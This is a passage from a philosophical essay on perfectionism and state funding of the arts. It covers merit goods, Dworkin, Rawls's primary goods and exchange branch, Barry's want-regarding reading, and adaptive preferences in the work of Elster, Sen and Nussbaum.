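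The American philosopher Joel Feinberg tried to justify public arts funding to a taxpayer who has no interest in art and resents paying for it. *Art in Public* (The Other Journal, 2009) describes him as arguing that art's intrinsic value gives her a reason to support it even if she doesn't want to. This reason depends on attitudes that would be worth having rather than on her current ones. The philosopher Richard Manning found two gaps in the argument. Feinberg had not shown that art's aesthetic value is intrinsically valuable. He also had not answered the taxpayer's complaint that people should pay only for what benefits them, because showing that art is valuable in itself does not show that it benefits her.

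The second gap is more serious, and a perfectionist can close it only by rejecting the taxpayer's principle. Rejecting it is less extreme than it sounds, because many people think their taxes should pay for famine relief abroad or for protecting a species they will never see, even though they don't expect to benefit from either.

Nagel offered a simpler defence, which the economist Michael Rushton (2026) quotes with approval in *Liberal Arts*. Nagel thought reasonable people could agree that some things are good in themselves even if they disagree about which ones, and that this agreement was enough to justify ordinary tax support for identifying and promoting them. Rushton wants American arts policy to include a little perfectionism of this kind. He complains that policymakers now ask only for more art and more participation, and he regards guaranteed incomes for artists as the extreme case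 of refusing to judge.

But Nagel's agreement is too general to justify any particular grant. A taxpayer can accept that some things are good in themselves and think that football is one of them. To justify a grant to an opera house, Nagel would also need a fair way of deciding which goods to support, one that people could accept even when it went against them.

### Merit goods

In 1959, the economist Richard Musgrave introduced the related idea of "merit wants", which a government meets in violation of consumer sovereignty, the principle that people's own choices should decide what an economy produces. His examples included school lunches and subsidised housing for the poor, which markets could also supply. *Merit goods* (2021) describes how a government may increase consumption of such goods even against consumers' wishes, partly for their own benefit.

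Only some merit goods depend on an ideal, although the category can look perfectionist. Musgrave (2018), in *Merit Goods*, an encyclopedia entry he first wrote in 1987, says the term has no generally agreed use. It can cover cases where people's "higher" preferences override their "lower" ones, as when a smoker who wants to quit votes for a tobacco tax. Musgrave thought this was compatible with consumer sovereignty. The term can also cover gifts that reflect the donor's preferences. If taxpayers will pay for a poor family's milk but not its beer, providing only milk satisfies the taxpayers' wants, but not necessarily the family's.

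Musgrave thought the term "merit goods" fitted best where a community's values restrain individual choice. He expected sceptics to dismiss such values as fashion, and replied that they develop over a long history of people living together. That history may explain why people hold them so firmly, but a community can hand down contempt for a minority in the same way. The case for funding poetry because it is excellent depends on whether it is excellent, and a long tradition of admiring it is only weak evidence that it is. Many economists rejected merit goods because the idea conflicted with consumer sovereignty. Perfectionists have a different reason to be dissatisfied, since Musgrave never said what makes a good meritorious apart from the fact that a community values it.

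### Dworkin's defence of a rich culture

Ronald Dworkin tried to justify public support for art without ranking people's lives. In a 1985 essay, which Jack Hume discusses in *Neutrality, Cultural Literacy, and Arts Funding* (2024), Dworkin wrote that no government should assume that looking at a Titian is more worthwhile than watching football on television. He argued instead for protecting the structure of a culture, the range of forms and possibilities that people draw on when they make or enjoy particular things. He thought each generation should hold this structure in trust for the next.

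Dworkin's argument treats culture as a public good. A theatre can turn away people without tickets, but nobody can exclude them from the wider culture that its plays help to shape. Popular films and songs borrow from high art, so even people who never go to the theatre benefit from high art. Because people can benefit without paying, private buyers will spend too little on the arts, as they would on clean air, and taxes can make up the difference.

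The argument has two weak points. Borrowing goes in both directions, since composers also use folk tunes, so it isn't clear why the money should go to opera instead of dance halls. Dworkin also needs to explain why a richer culture is better. Suppose two towns will have equally satisfied residents in fifty years, but one will have lost its theatre, its poetry and half its musical styles. People who grew up there won't miss what they never knew. If Dworkin prefers the other town, he values a rich culture for more than the satisfaction it produces, and his principle is ideal-regarding even though it doesn't say that anyone's way of life is better than anyone else's.

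Hume defends arts funding on grounds of "cultural literacy". Art from many traditions helps people understand their neighbours and be understood by them, and it changes public spaces and everyday conversation even for people who never visit a gallery. This counts as a sincere neutral justification only if arts funding promotes cultural literacy efficiently and effectively compared with the alternatives. The philosopher Harry Brighouse was sceptical of such arguments. He pointed out that an arts programme for a poor inner city mainly helps residents who like art, and that justice would require redistributing wealth for residents to spend as they chose.

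Even if Hume is right, the argument supports art that helps people understand each other, which may not be the best art. A competent mural could do more for cultural literacy than a superb string quartet. *Art in Service of the State* (Myers 2025) argues that a state may pay for art that helps to legitimise it, because the state has a duty to keep itself stable. Myers denies that such funding must be objectionable propaganda or too easy to abuse. But this argument may not favour the best art either, since a dull statue might serve the purpose perfectly well. A perfectionist who relies on either argument may therefore get the money for the wrong works.

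### Whether governments can recognise excellence

If a town funds art for its excellence, someone has to decide which art is excellent, and many people think governments are bad at this. Wall separates doubts about particular cases from a general distrust of governments' ability to promote excellence. Perfectionists can accept that officials in one country may have terrible taste, or that no state could do much good by promoting friendship directly. A general distrust would be more damaging, because if states nearly always fail to promote excellence, perfectionists would have reason to tell them to stop trying.

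One reply is that governments too incompetent to promote excellence may also be too incompetent to enforce justice. This is only partly convincing. A society needs courts, so it has to accept some judicial mistakes, but it doesn't need its government to judge poetry. Institutions can still reduce the risk. A council could let musicians choose which concerts to fund, or add public money to private donations, and legal rights can limit how officials use their power. Araujo and Junior (2026), in *Liberal political perfectionism*, also argue that the theory's high ideals don't make it less applicable in actual liberal democracies.

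A related objection is that a good adds nothing to a person's life unless that person endorses it. This is very plausible for worship, since a man gains little from prayers he thinks are nonsense. It is less clear for art. Wall imagines people with no opinion about art who visit museums because the government gives them a tax break. They may benefit from the visits as long as they don't feel alienated from what they see. The objection is also stronger against forcing people into an activity than against closing off a worthless one, because people who lose a worthless option may still have plenty of good ones that they endorse.

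### Taxes and respect

Perfectionists often point out that subsidies and education needn't force anyone to do anything. The push-pin players can stay out of the poetry room, but they still have to pay the tax that funds it. Wall (2017), in *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, allows that on one way of using the words, "noncoercive" perfectionism is indirectly coercive. Raz thought that taxation was coercive and that only protecting and promoting everyone's autonomy could justify it.

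How strongly the tax counts against the poetry room depends on what else the town would do with the money. If it would otherwise build the push-pin hall, all five residents would pay the same tax either way, so the tax is no objection to poetry in particular. If it would otherwise build nothing and return the money, the council is taxing people for the sake of excellence and owes them a justification.

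Jonathan Quong, a leading critic of perfectionism, argues that a state that steers citizens towards better pursuits presumes that some of them can't form and pursue a view of the good for themselves, and so denies their equal moral status. This objection doesn't apply to a council that funds a quartet because great music ought to exist, since the council is making no judgment about how well its residents run their lives. It is more relevant if the council funds the quartet to improve its residents, but perfectionists reply that you can think someone has made a mistake without thinking them incapable of judgment.

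Turner (2024) also disagrees with Quong, arguing in *Paternalism at a Distance* that the distance between state and citizen makes state paternalism less objectionable than paternalism between individuals. A government must still reassure people that it doesn't think itself better than them. This seems right about most arts grants, which don't single anyone out, though a poster campaign urging push-pin players to read more would be harder to defend.

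The philosopher Matthew Kramer compares a state that tries to edify its citizens to a village busybody who hands out homemade fudge to encourage her neighbours to live properly. Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, replies that Kramer assumes what he needs to prove. If states have a duty to help people live well, they are not meddling when they do so. The reply is fair, but Tahzib then has to show that states have this duty.

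Martha Nussbaum objects that a government that denigrates a person's doctrines treats that person as less than fully equal. She accepts that respect is owed to persons and not to their doctrines, but thinks that a person's search for meaning is closely bound up with those doctrines. Wall replies that people can revise their beliefs, so a state can respect them by giving them good reasons for its policy. He also asks how reasonable a doctrine must be to earn this protection. If its holders must weigh evidence carefully, many popular views won't qualify. Nussbaum requires only that a view come from a person's efforts to find meaning in life, which would protect astrology too. Wall doubts that a standard this low still expresses respect for people's ability to reason.

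Nussbaum's objection is strongest where a policy concerns people's identity. A government that funded one religion's art on the grounds that the religion was true would insult everyone who did not share it. A grant to a string quartet would not insult people in the same way, because few people define themselves by rejecting string quartets.

People disagree about justice as well as about the good life, which is a problem for critics who want to keep only the second kind of disagreement out of politics. *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again* (2014) argues that Quong has not solved this problem. If the town's residents disagree about whether the rich should pay more for the new building, the council still has to choose a tax, and some residents will think the result unjust. Quong would allow the council to act on a disputed view about the tax but not on a disputed view about poetry. One difference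 is that the council has to decide who pays but can avoid ranking poetry and push-pin by holding a vote. This shows that the council could do without a view about poetry, but not that acting on one would be disrespectful.

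## Rawls's position between utilitarianism and perfectionism

A council that declines to rank poetry above push-pin could ask whether its residents have the rights, opportunities and money that people need for almost any way of life, rather than counting their wants. Rawls says in the *Preface for the Revised Edition* of *A Theory of Justice* (1990) that these "primary goods" are defined by people's needs as citizens, not by their preferences. He had been less clear in 1971, and Barry thought the original theory was still about satisfying wants.

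Rawls proposed two principles of justice. The first gives each person an equal right to the most extensive set of basic liberties, such as the vote and freedom of conscience, that everyone can have together. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they are attached to positions that everyone has a fair chance to obtain, and only if they do the most for the least advantaged, a condition Rawls called the difference principle. The first principle has priority, so under reasonably favourable conditions a society may not trade anyone's basic liberties for prosperity. Rawls argued that people would choose these principles in the "original position", an imagined meeting at which nobody knows their own place in society, talents or aims.

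### Why Rawls called his principles ideal-regarding

In section 50 of the book, Rawls put his principles in the same class as perfectionism because they don't treat equally strong satisfactions as equally valuable. Satisfying a desire that conflicts with justice has "no value at all". Suppose one of the town's five residents holds prayer meetings that upset the other four. If the council banned the meetings, each of the four would gain 4 and the worshipper would lose 10, so the total would rise by 6. Under Rawls's first principle, the worshipper keeps her freedom of religion, and the four gains would count for nothing even if they were ten times as large.

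This goes further than Harsanyi's exclusion of malice. The four neighbours may bear the worshipper no ill will and sincerely fear for her soul. Harsanyi would then have to count their wish, and could protect the worshipper only if satisfying it would cause more loss than gain. Rawls ignores the wish, whatever its motive, because the town could satisfy it only by violating a just arrangement.

Rawls also wanted society to encourage certain character traits, above all a sense of justice, which is an effective desire to follow just rules because they are just. Institutions influence what people come to want, and a just system would not last if its members grew up indifferent to it. A utilitarian may encourage the same trait if it leads to more satisfaction. But Rawls pointed out that the utilitarian's advice depends on what people already want, whereas his own theory always recommends a sense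 of justice.

Finally, his principles refer only to liberties and other primary goods, not to the amount or distribution of welfare. Rawls doubted that anyone could measure welfare without making moral assumptions. One familiar and seemingly fair proposal scores each person 0 in their worst possible situation and 1 in their best. It implies that, other things being equal, a society can raise its total by teaching people to have simple desires, since such people are easier to bring close to 1. Rawls concluded that the choice between measures is itself a moral question, and he thought it best to give up adding and comparing welfare.

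Primary goods also pose a measurement problem. As Scanlon points out, Rawls needs at least a rough ranking of bundles of these goods, such as different combinations of income and liberties, that it would be rational for anyone to accept whatever their aims. But a hermit and a shopkeeper may disagree about how much income makes up for a lost opportunity. The priority of liberty settles only some comparisons between bundles.

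### An ideal of the person without a standard of excellence

A perfectionist starts with a view of human excellence and looks for institutions that promote it. Rawls instead assumed only that people in the original position want primary goods, and asked which principles they would choose. The chosen principles then rule out some desires and require citizens to have a sense of justice. Together these requirements make up what he called a "partial ideal of the person".

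The ideal is partial because it covers only a small part of a person's life. It requires citizens to be just, but leaves open whether they read poems, play push-pin or count blades of grass. Rawls thought it still provided an "Archimedean point", a fixed place from which to judge a society without relying on either its members' present wants or a standard of excellence. This is what he meant by saying that his theory occupies an intermediate position between perfectionism and utilitarianism.

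A perfectionist might object that Rawls lets the state train children to be just but forbids the same kind of training when the aim is to make them cultured. Scanlon answers with Rawls's conditions for paternalism. The person must lack the reason or will to decide alone at the time, and must be able to see later that the interference was justified. The interference must also be guided by the principles of justice and the person's own settled aims, or by the primary goods if nobody knows those aims. Teaching small children to be fair can meet these conditions, but steering adults towards poetry usually can't, because adults who disagree about poetry can still reason for themselves.

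Scanlon adds that later approval is not enough, since any successful indoctrination can produce it. In Rawls's defence, he points out that a sense of justice doesn't leave people open to exploitation, and that almost everyone has reason to want the friendship and trust that depend on it. This answers the objection fairly well for adults. But a perfectionist can still say that schools should teach children to love music too, since children can't yet decide for themselves and many will be grateful later.

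### Rawls's argument against perfectionism

Rawls rejected perfectionism, though unlike Bentham he accepted that some tastes are better than others. "Comparisons of intrinsic value can obviously be made," he wrote, and he thought it was often beyond question that one person's work was better than another's. But he denied that such comparisons should determine people's rights or their shares of what a society produces.

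Rawls's main argument against perfectionism is that people in the original position would find it too risky. They know that they may have religious, moral or cultural aims that they could not bear to endanger, but they don't know which. If they agreed to maximise excellence by some standard, one of them might turn out to be a devout member of a sect that the standard ranks low, and she might lose some of her religious freedom so that others could achieve more. Since nobody can rule out being that person, Rawls concluded that they would agree only to the greatest equal liberty for everyone.

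Rawls thought people in the original position could safely agree on a list of primary goods, though not on a standard of excellence, because people generally want such goods whatever their aims. The list therefore does not set one person's way of life above another's. He thought they would choose perfectionism only if we supposed that they already accepted a duty to produce people of a certain style and grace, or to advance knowledge and the arts, which would make the original position very different.

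Rawls also argued that a society that maximised excellence might have very unequal rights. Suppose it has ten years of advanced schooling to divide between two children. Each year adds 2 points of excellence if it goes to the gifted child and 1 point if it goes to the other. An equal split yields 15 points, and giving all ten years to the gifted child yields 20. Equal shares would be best only if the benefit of each extra year fell fast enough to offset the difference in talent. Rawls saw little reason to expect this in general, and thought that the additional contribution from talented people might even grow as they receive more. The same reasoning applies to rights and liberties.

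For this reason he did not want equal liberty to depend on everyone's achievements or potential being equally valuable. He thought people's achievements are not equally valuable, and that even if their potential were, equal rights might not produce the most excellence. In his view, citizens have equal rights because they are all "moral persons", who have aims of their own and are capable of a sense of justice, whatever they achieve.

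The argument from unequal rights applies only to a state that pursues excellence above everything else. Rawls admitted that views that weigh excellence against other aims are "not easy to argue against". His main objection to them was that people in the original position have no basis for accepting even a modest principle of perfection. He added that standards of excellence are imprecise when applied to politics, however well they work within a tradition. His example was the claim that certain sexual relationships are shameful and that the law should forbid them for the good of the people involved. He thought people often make this claim when they can't show that the relationships harm anyone or violate a duty, and that they are then likely to be following subtle aesthetic preferences and personal feelings about propriety.

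This warning has considerable historical support, but it concerns coercion and is a weaker reason to oppose a grant to an orchestra. If a panel of musicians misjudges a quartet, some money goes to the wrong players, which is a much smaller wrong than imprisoning someone for a relationship that harms nobody.

### Perfectionist replies

Perfectionists can complain that Rawls designed the original position so that they would lose. If some ways of life are better than others, it seems arbitrary to hide that fact from people who are choosing principles for a whole society. Scanlon takes the complaint seriously and does not think Rawls refuted perfectionism. On his reading, Rawls offers a rival ideal, in which institutions are just only if we can defend them to each member by what they do for that member's good, as the member sees it. The original position hides facts about value because some citizens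 might be unable to accept, from their own point of view, a justification that relied on them.

If Scanlon is right, the argument from the original position mainly shows what follows from that ideal and can't persuade someone who rejects it. The argument is still useful, because many people drawn to perfectionism also believe that a government owes each citizen a justification of this kind.

In *A perfectionist original position?*, Laborde (2024) describes how Tahzib tried to satisfy both beliefs by redesigning the original position in a 2022 book. Tahzib's parties still don't know whether they will be Christians or atheists, but they want to flourish as much as they can, and they know that some ways of life involve more flourishing than others. They would be afraid of becoming drug addicts or spending their lives counting blades of grass, so they would want the state to create conditions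 that encourage better lives.

They would not sacrifice everything else for this. In *Perfectionism, Public Reason, and Excellences*, Mang sets out the order of Tahzib's principles. Equal basic liberties come first and fair equality of opportunity second. The difference principle and a principle of perfection share last place, and society must balance them by judgment. The town could therefore give its poorest residents slightly less income to keep a theatre open, but it could not close a church to improve people's taste.

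This order exposes a gap in Rawls's argument. The fear of losing one's religious freedom is a good reason to reject a principle that can override liberty, but a much weaker reason to reject one that ranks below liberty, since people would then risk only some money. Rawls's remaining objection is that they have no shared standard for deciding how to spend it, and Tahzib answers by proposing a very thin one.

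Laborde doubts that Tahzib's parties would put liberty first. She imagines a cult that preaches blind obedience to its leader and drives its members to suicide. Parties who fear leading a worthless life might well allow the state to restrict the cult's preaching and public meetings, as some European countries do. Tahzib insists they would not. But Rawls's parties protect religious freedom because they have a deep interest in forming and revising their own aims, even if they choose badly, and Laborde finds no such interest in Tahzib's version. She also compares the agreement to a blank cheque, because the parties promise to promote flourishing before anyone has worked out what it is.

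Her objection weakens Tahzib's derivation of the principles more than his ranking of them. He could give his parties the missing interest, but it would sometimes conflict with their wish to flourish, and he would have to explain why it should always take priority. Mang also raises the practical difficulty that a strict order of priority could delay support for excellence indefinitely, because in a society with serious inequalities there is always more to do for liberty and opportunity.

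Rawls had another reason for keeping the state out of judgments about people's pursuits. He counted the social bases of self-respect among the primary goods, and he thought self-respect includes a secure conviction that one's plan of life is worth carrying out. A push-pin player may lose some of that conviction if the town honours only poets. Wall describes two replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The first is that people can take pride in their society's achievements even if they play no part in them, as a push-pin player might be proud of the town's orchestra. The second is that perhaps self-respect matters only when it is merited, so people need worthwhile lives and not just the conviction that their lives are worthwhile. The first reply could be true of many people, though it depends on how the town treats those who don't care for orchestras. The second assumes a standard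 of worth, and Rawls thought citizens could not agree on one.

Some perfectionists see no conflict between their view and Rawls's. Joseph Chan defends a moderate perfectionism that does not base laws on any complete doctrine of the good life. De Araújo (2024), in *A compatibilidade entre o perfeccionismo moderado de Joseph Chan*, argues that Rawls's arguments do not defeat this view and that it is fully compatible with his theory. De Araújo relies on Rawls's "Aristotelian principle", the generalisation that people prefer activities that draw on more of their abilities. But Rawls offered this as a claim about psychology, not as a standard that the grass-counter fails to meet. Full compatibility is also hard to reconcile with Rawls's views on public funding for opera.

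### Paying for the arts

Rawls expected people to pursue excellence through voluntary associations, much as they form churches. These associations could support themselves by gifts and by charging for what they provide, but they could not claim tax money on the grounds that their activities were worth more than other people's. Rawls applied this explicitly to universities, opera and the theatre, which a government may not subsidise for their intrinsic value at significant expense to people who get no compensating benefit. It may subsidise them if doing so helps to secure the equal liberties and serves the long-term interests of the least advantaged. A medical school that trains doctors for poor districts would probably qualify, but a subsidy for an opera house would be harder to justify on these grounds.

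Rawls did leave another way to fund the arts. He divided a just government's economic work into four branches, which keep markets competitive, maintain employment, provide a social minimum and prevent wealth from becoming too concentrated. A fifth, the "exchange branch", would have its own representative body and pay for public goods that justice does not require. It follows a rule proposed in 1896 by the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. Voters consider each project together with a plan for dividing its cost, and the project goes ahead only if everyone, or nearly everyone, agrees to both.

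Suppose the poetry room costs $1,000. One resident would pay up to $700 for it, two would pay up to $200 each, and two don't want it. An equal tax of $200 each would fail because the last two would be paying for something they don't value. But the room is worth $1,100 to the residents in total, so they can divide the cost in a way that leaves nobody worse off. The first resident could pay $640 and the next two $180 each, while the last two would pay nothing and have no reason to object. If the room were worth only $900 in total, every division would leave someone worse off, and Wicksell would call the room a waste of money.

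Citizens can use the exchange branch for any reason, including a belief that poetry is one of the highest human achievements. The keenest resident may offer $700 because she thinks the town ought to have poetry, even if she seldom reads any. Rawls could therefore say that a just society may spend a large part of its resources on culture if its citizens choose to. But the resident's belief affects the result only through the amount she is willing to pay. The exchange branch treats her conviction about excellence the same way as her neighbour's fondness for skittles. This part of the system is therefore very close to being want-regarding, though it operates within limits set by principles that are not.

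Rawls acknowledged serious practical difficulties. If the keenest resident claims that the room is worth only $550 to her, the stated total falls to $950 and the town doesn't build it, although everyone could have gained. His claim that the arrangement taxes no one "without his consent" is also in tension with his willingness to accept approximate unanimity, since a few objectors may then have to pay.

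A deeper limitation is that Wicksell's rule assumes a just distribution of income and property. Without one, willingness to pay partly reflects undeserved wealth, and a veto protects holdings that people should not have had. No existing society clearly meets Rawls's conditions, so his exchange branch shows how a just society could fund an opera house but gives little guidance to a real council whose theatre will close next year. Someone who thinks the closure would be a great loss has reason to find this unsatisfactory, even if she agrees with Rawls about how a just society should work.

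### Barry's reply

According to Weale, Barry interpreted Rawls's theory as want-regarding in *The Liberal Theory of Justice* (1973), a book-length critique of Rawls. Barber (1975), in *Justifying Justice*, cites an article by Barry from the same year for the claim that the theory is not convincingly ideal-regarding.

The case for this reading starts from Rawls's 1971 description of primary goods as things that rational people want whatever else they want. Money is useful to both the poet and the push-pin player, and freedom of religion protects believers and atheists alike. If these goods matter because they help people get what they want, then distributing them fairly seems to give everyone a fair chance of satisfying their wants. Barry had called non-discrimination want-regarding for a similar reason.

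The book's history gives this reading some support. Rawls records that the philosopher Allan Gibbard criticised an early version of the veil of ignorance, the device that hides people's aims from them in the original position. Rawls developed the idea of primary goods in response, so they entered the theory to help explain what people could want without knowing their particular aims. He also wrote that the theory of these goods depends on psychological premises that might be wrong, which would be an odd thing to say if the goods rested on an ideal.

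Self-respect fits the reading less well. Rawls added it after another critic, David Diamond, complained that he had neglected status. Barber observes that Rawls left it out where he presented primary goods as means to people's ends, and that it later acquires a moral depth that a mere means would lack. People don't usually want self-respect the way they want money, as a means to their other aims.

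The invariance test shows more directly that Rawls's principles are ideal-regarding by Barry's own definition. Suppose two towns have identical satisfaction scores, but everyone can vote in the first, while a few families make all the decisions in the second and everyone else is happy to let them. Rawls ranks the first town higher. He said there was no place for asking whether people's desire to be superiors or inferiors might be strong enough to justify autocratic rule.

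A defender of Barry could answer that primary goods are only a proxy for satisfaction, which is hard to measure. To test this, suppose careful research showed that most people would rather have a wise ruler choose their religion and occupation than choose for themselves. If primary goods are simply what people want, the list should change, and liberty should lose its special place on it.

In his 1990 preface, Rawls admitted that the first edition of *A Theory of Justice* had left it "ambiguous" whether primary goods depend only on human psychology or also on a moral conception of the person, and he chose the second. Citizens have two "moral powers", the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. They have a higher-order interest in developing and using both, and primary goods are what they need for this as free and equal members of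 society. Freedom of conscience therefore stays on the list whatever psychological research finds, because people who let a ruler choose for them need the freedom to change their minds as much as anyone else.

Weale concludes that Barry's interpretation went against the letter of the 1971 text but was true to the spirit of one strand in it. That seems right. Rawls's principles were ideal-regarding from the beginning, but his explanation of why primary goods matter could be read as either want-regarding or ideal-regarding, and some of the older wording survives in the revised edition. Gledhill (2021), in *A Theory of Justice as Rorschach Test*, takes his title from Barry's joke about the ink-blot test, in which people see what they bring to it. He applies the joke to Barry, arguing that Barry and other early readers approached the book with fixed ideas of what a liberal theory must be. They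 may have done so, but Rawls admitted the ambiguity, so they were not entirely at fault.

Barry also had an objection that did not depend on how he classified the theory. He thought that principles chosen by people in the original position, who take no interest in one another's welfare, would neglect the relations between citizens. In a poor society it may be better to be rich than poor, but it doesn't follow that everyone is better off in a rich society, which has more noise and uses up more resources. Rawls could reply that the difference principle expresses a kind of fraternity, because those with more talent gain only in ways that help those with less. But this covers only some of the relations Barry had in mind.

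Having resolved the ambiguity this way, Rawls could no longer answer perfectionists by saying that his theory starts only from what people happen to want. Both sides now start from an ideal, though Rawls's is much less demanding. A man who counts blades of grass, votes and respects his neighbours' rights satisfies it as fully as a great poet does. Scanlon suggests judging this ideal by whether it is more controversial than the conclusions it supports. It does well by that test, since few people in a democracy would deny that citizens should be free to choose and revise their own aims. But many of them also think their taxes should help pay for an opera house, and they can accept Rawls's ideal of the person without accepting his ban on such subsidies.

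## Wants shaped by hardship and institutions

Another reason Rawls had for not basing justice on people's present wants is that institutions help to produce them. In section 41 of *A Theory of Justice*, he called an economic system "a way of creating and fashioning wants in the future" as well as a way of satisfying existing wants. How people work together now affects what they will want later and what kind of people they will be. Rawls thought this was obvious, and noted that economists as different as Alfred Marshall and Karl Marx had stressed it.

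Institutions shape what people want, which is a problem for anyone who judges institutions by how well they satisfy people. Suppose a town can organise its work in one large factory or in many small workshops. People who grow up with the factory come to like its regular hours, and score it at 8 and the workshops at 5. People who grow up with the workshops come to like their independence and give the opposite scores. Whichever system the town chooses, residents surveyed thirty years later will rate it higher than the alternative, so predicting the survey's result can't help the council decide.

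Rawls concluded that choosing an economic system always involves some view of what is good for people, even if nobody states it and the choice happens by default. A utilitarian can choose by predicting how much satisfaction each system will produce, but that choice depends on the wants a society starts with, which Rawls thought might influence its path forever.

In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes Cass Sunstein's legal version of this argument. People tend to value a thing more once they own it, as the students with the coffee mugs did. A law that gives someone a right may therefore strengthen their wish to keep it, so that wish can't by itself justify the law.

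A utilitarian council might try to break the tie between the factory and the workshops by asking which system would bring people closer to having everything they want. That would bring back the zero-one scale, which Rawls criticised in section 49 for favouring people with simple desires. Suppose one school teaches children to want plain food, a dry house and a daily walk, while another teaches them to want travel, music and scientific research. If an income of $20,000 a year puts a graduate of the first school at 0.9 and a graduate of the second at 0.5, then by this measure the council should close the second school. Rawls added that, on this scale, easily satisfied people would generally have stronger claims on resources.

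A utilitarian can reject the zero-one scale, and Rawls said that anyone who dislikes these results must find another. A different scale might score a musician who has half of what she wants above a walker who has nearly everything he wants. But somebody has to decide how far above, and the two people's wants don't determine the answer.

### Elster's sour grapes

The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster made this problem central to the debate about utilitarianism in *Sour grapes* (1982). He asked why satisfying wants should be the test of justice when "a process that preempts the choice" may have shaped those wants. In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. On the utilitarian view, excluding the fox from the grapes does him no harm, since he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he expects never to get them, so his lack of interest is a poor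 justification for excluding him.

Strictly speaking, the fox in the fable falsely believes the grapes are sour, and tasting one would correct him. A fox who stopped wanting grapes wouldn't be mistaken about anything, so more information wouldn't help him.

Elster called the process adaptive preference formation. It happens without a person's control or awareness, unlike deliberate character-building, as when a man who knows he can't afford good wine trains himself to stop wanting it. Elster also distinguished adaptation from learning. Someone who has tried both city and country life and settled on one will probably keep that preference, whereas someone who has merely adapted will prefer the city while living there and the country after moving. He also excluded wishful thinking, which changes how people see their situation rather than what they want, and preferences instilled through manipulation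 by another person.

Elster tests for adaptation by asking whether the person was free to do otherwise. If a woman wants to stay at home, and is free to stay or to take a job, necessity can't have shaped her want. A council can apply this test by trusting a preference for one of several real options more than a preference for the only option available.

Nussbaum thinks the rule condemns too much. Children who want to fly like birds give up the wish, and are probably better off for it. She herself wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and most people with such ambitions adjust them to what they can do. These changes have the same structure as the fox's, but nobody would call them unjust. Elster had in mind people under feudalism who did not aspire to political equality. Nussbaum argues that their case is different because people have a right to political equality, and that Elster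 can't explain the difference without a theory of what people are owed.

Elster could answer that he was describing which wants are autonomous, and that a want can fail his test without doing harm. But then a council couldn't tell from his account alone which adapted wants it should try to change.

### Contentment in bad conditions

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen was mainly concerned with people who adapt to severe deprivation. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), he argued that adapting often makes sense for them, because people with little hope of change avoid a lot of disappointment by wanting less and taking pleasure in small mercies. But a measure of happiness or satisfied desire will then understate how badly off they are.

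Sen discussed the observation that a typical woman in rural India, if asked about her own welfare, might not understand the question, or might describe her family's welfare instead. Some writers had concluded that the idea of personal welfare did not apply in such societies. Sen replied that when a family gives women less food and medical care, a woman's failure to think of her own interests keeps the arrangement going. He calculated that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio of women to men had matched Africa's, which suggests that neglect can shorten lives even when few people complain.

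Sen also thought these attitudes could change with people's work. He cited Zarina Bhatty's study of women who made cheap cigarettes in Allahabad. Most had more money to spend and more say in spending it, and many thought women should have an income of their own. By contrast, Maria Mies found that the lace makers of Narsapur, who worked at home, did not regard lace-making as real work and could not bargain for a fair wage, although their lace sold on the world market. This fits Rawls's claim about economic systems, but the two groups lived in different towns and may have differed in other ways too.

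Nussbaum describes similar cases from her visits to India. Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but part of a woman's lot. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. She didn't protest, because she thought nothing would change. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Until a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not consider themselves malnourished. Afterwards they told Nussbaum, when she asked what had changed most, "We are cleaner now," and they demanded clean water and electricity from the local government.

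### The widows of 1944

Sen's best-known evidence comes from a survey by the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. According to Nussbaum's account of Sen's figures, 45.6 percent of widowers rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5 percent of widows did. None of the widows chose "indifferent", which Sen considered the more subjective answer. Since widows were an especially deprived group, he concluded that they had quietly accepted their condition, and that a utilitarian would mistake this acceptance for well-being. Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, place the survey in Singur, West Bengal. The survey's report is Lal and Seal's *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949).

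The gap between the widows and the widowers is very large, but its cause is uncertain. Nussbaum notes that privileged people may be unusually discontented once the person who looked after them is gone, so the widowers may have exaggerated. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that in Indian health surveys one member of a household often answers for another. If this happened in 1944, some of the widows' answers came from relatives.

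A rating of one's health is also a judgment, not a want. A widow who says she is well may want good health as much as anyone but not know that she lacks it. She would then be like the hiker at the polluted river, and a council could correct her mistake with a medical examination, without relying on any ideal of how she should live.

Sen later found a similar pattern across Indian states. Srinivasan and colleagues quote his 2002 observation that Kerala had India's highest literacy and longevity but also by far its highest rate of reported illness, while Bihar, with very poor schools and medical services, had one of the lowest. For the same diseases, people in the United States reported even more illness than people in Kerala. Sen's explanation was that educated people with access to doctors are better at recognising that they are ill.

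Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) tested this idea on individuals in *Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading*. If disadvantaged people fail to notice their illnesses, they should report no more illness than educated people do, but they reported more. According to Srinivasan and colleagues' summary of the results, people with no formal education had about two and a half times the odds of reporting a sickness in the previous 15 days as people with post-secondary education. Srinivasan and colleagues also found, in a national survey from 2014, that poorer people reported worse health.

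Both patterns can hold at once. Suppose that in a state with good clinics 20 percent of poor people and 15 percent of rich people report an illness, while in a state with bad clinics the figures are 8 and 5 percent. The poor report more illness than the rich in both states, but both groups report more in the state with good clinics. Some of Kerala's extra reported illness is probably real, since its people live longer and older people are ill more often. One study of Kerala, by Dilip, does give some support to Sen's view. The people who spent most were 41 percent more likely to report an illness than those who spent least, though Dilip thought that easier access to health care could create such differences.

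The individual results are strong evidence against the claim that deprived people don't report their suffering, but they don't show that deprived people report all of it. For example, if 60 of every 100 uneducated people are ill and 25 report it, while 10 of every 100 educated people are ill and all 10 report it, the uneducated report two and a half times as much illness but still leave more than half of theirs unreported. To measure how much they leave unreported, researchers would have to examine the people who answered the questions, and Srinivasan and colleagues say that nobody has yet established a reliable link between self-reports and clinical assessments.

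### The capability approach

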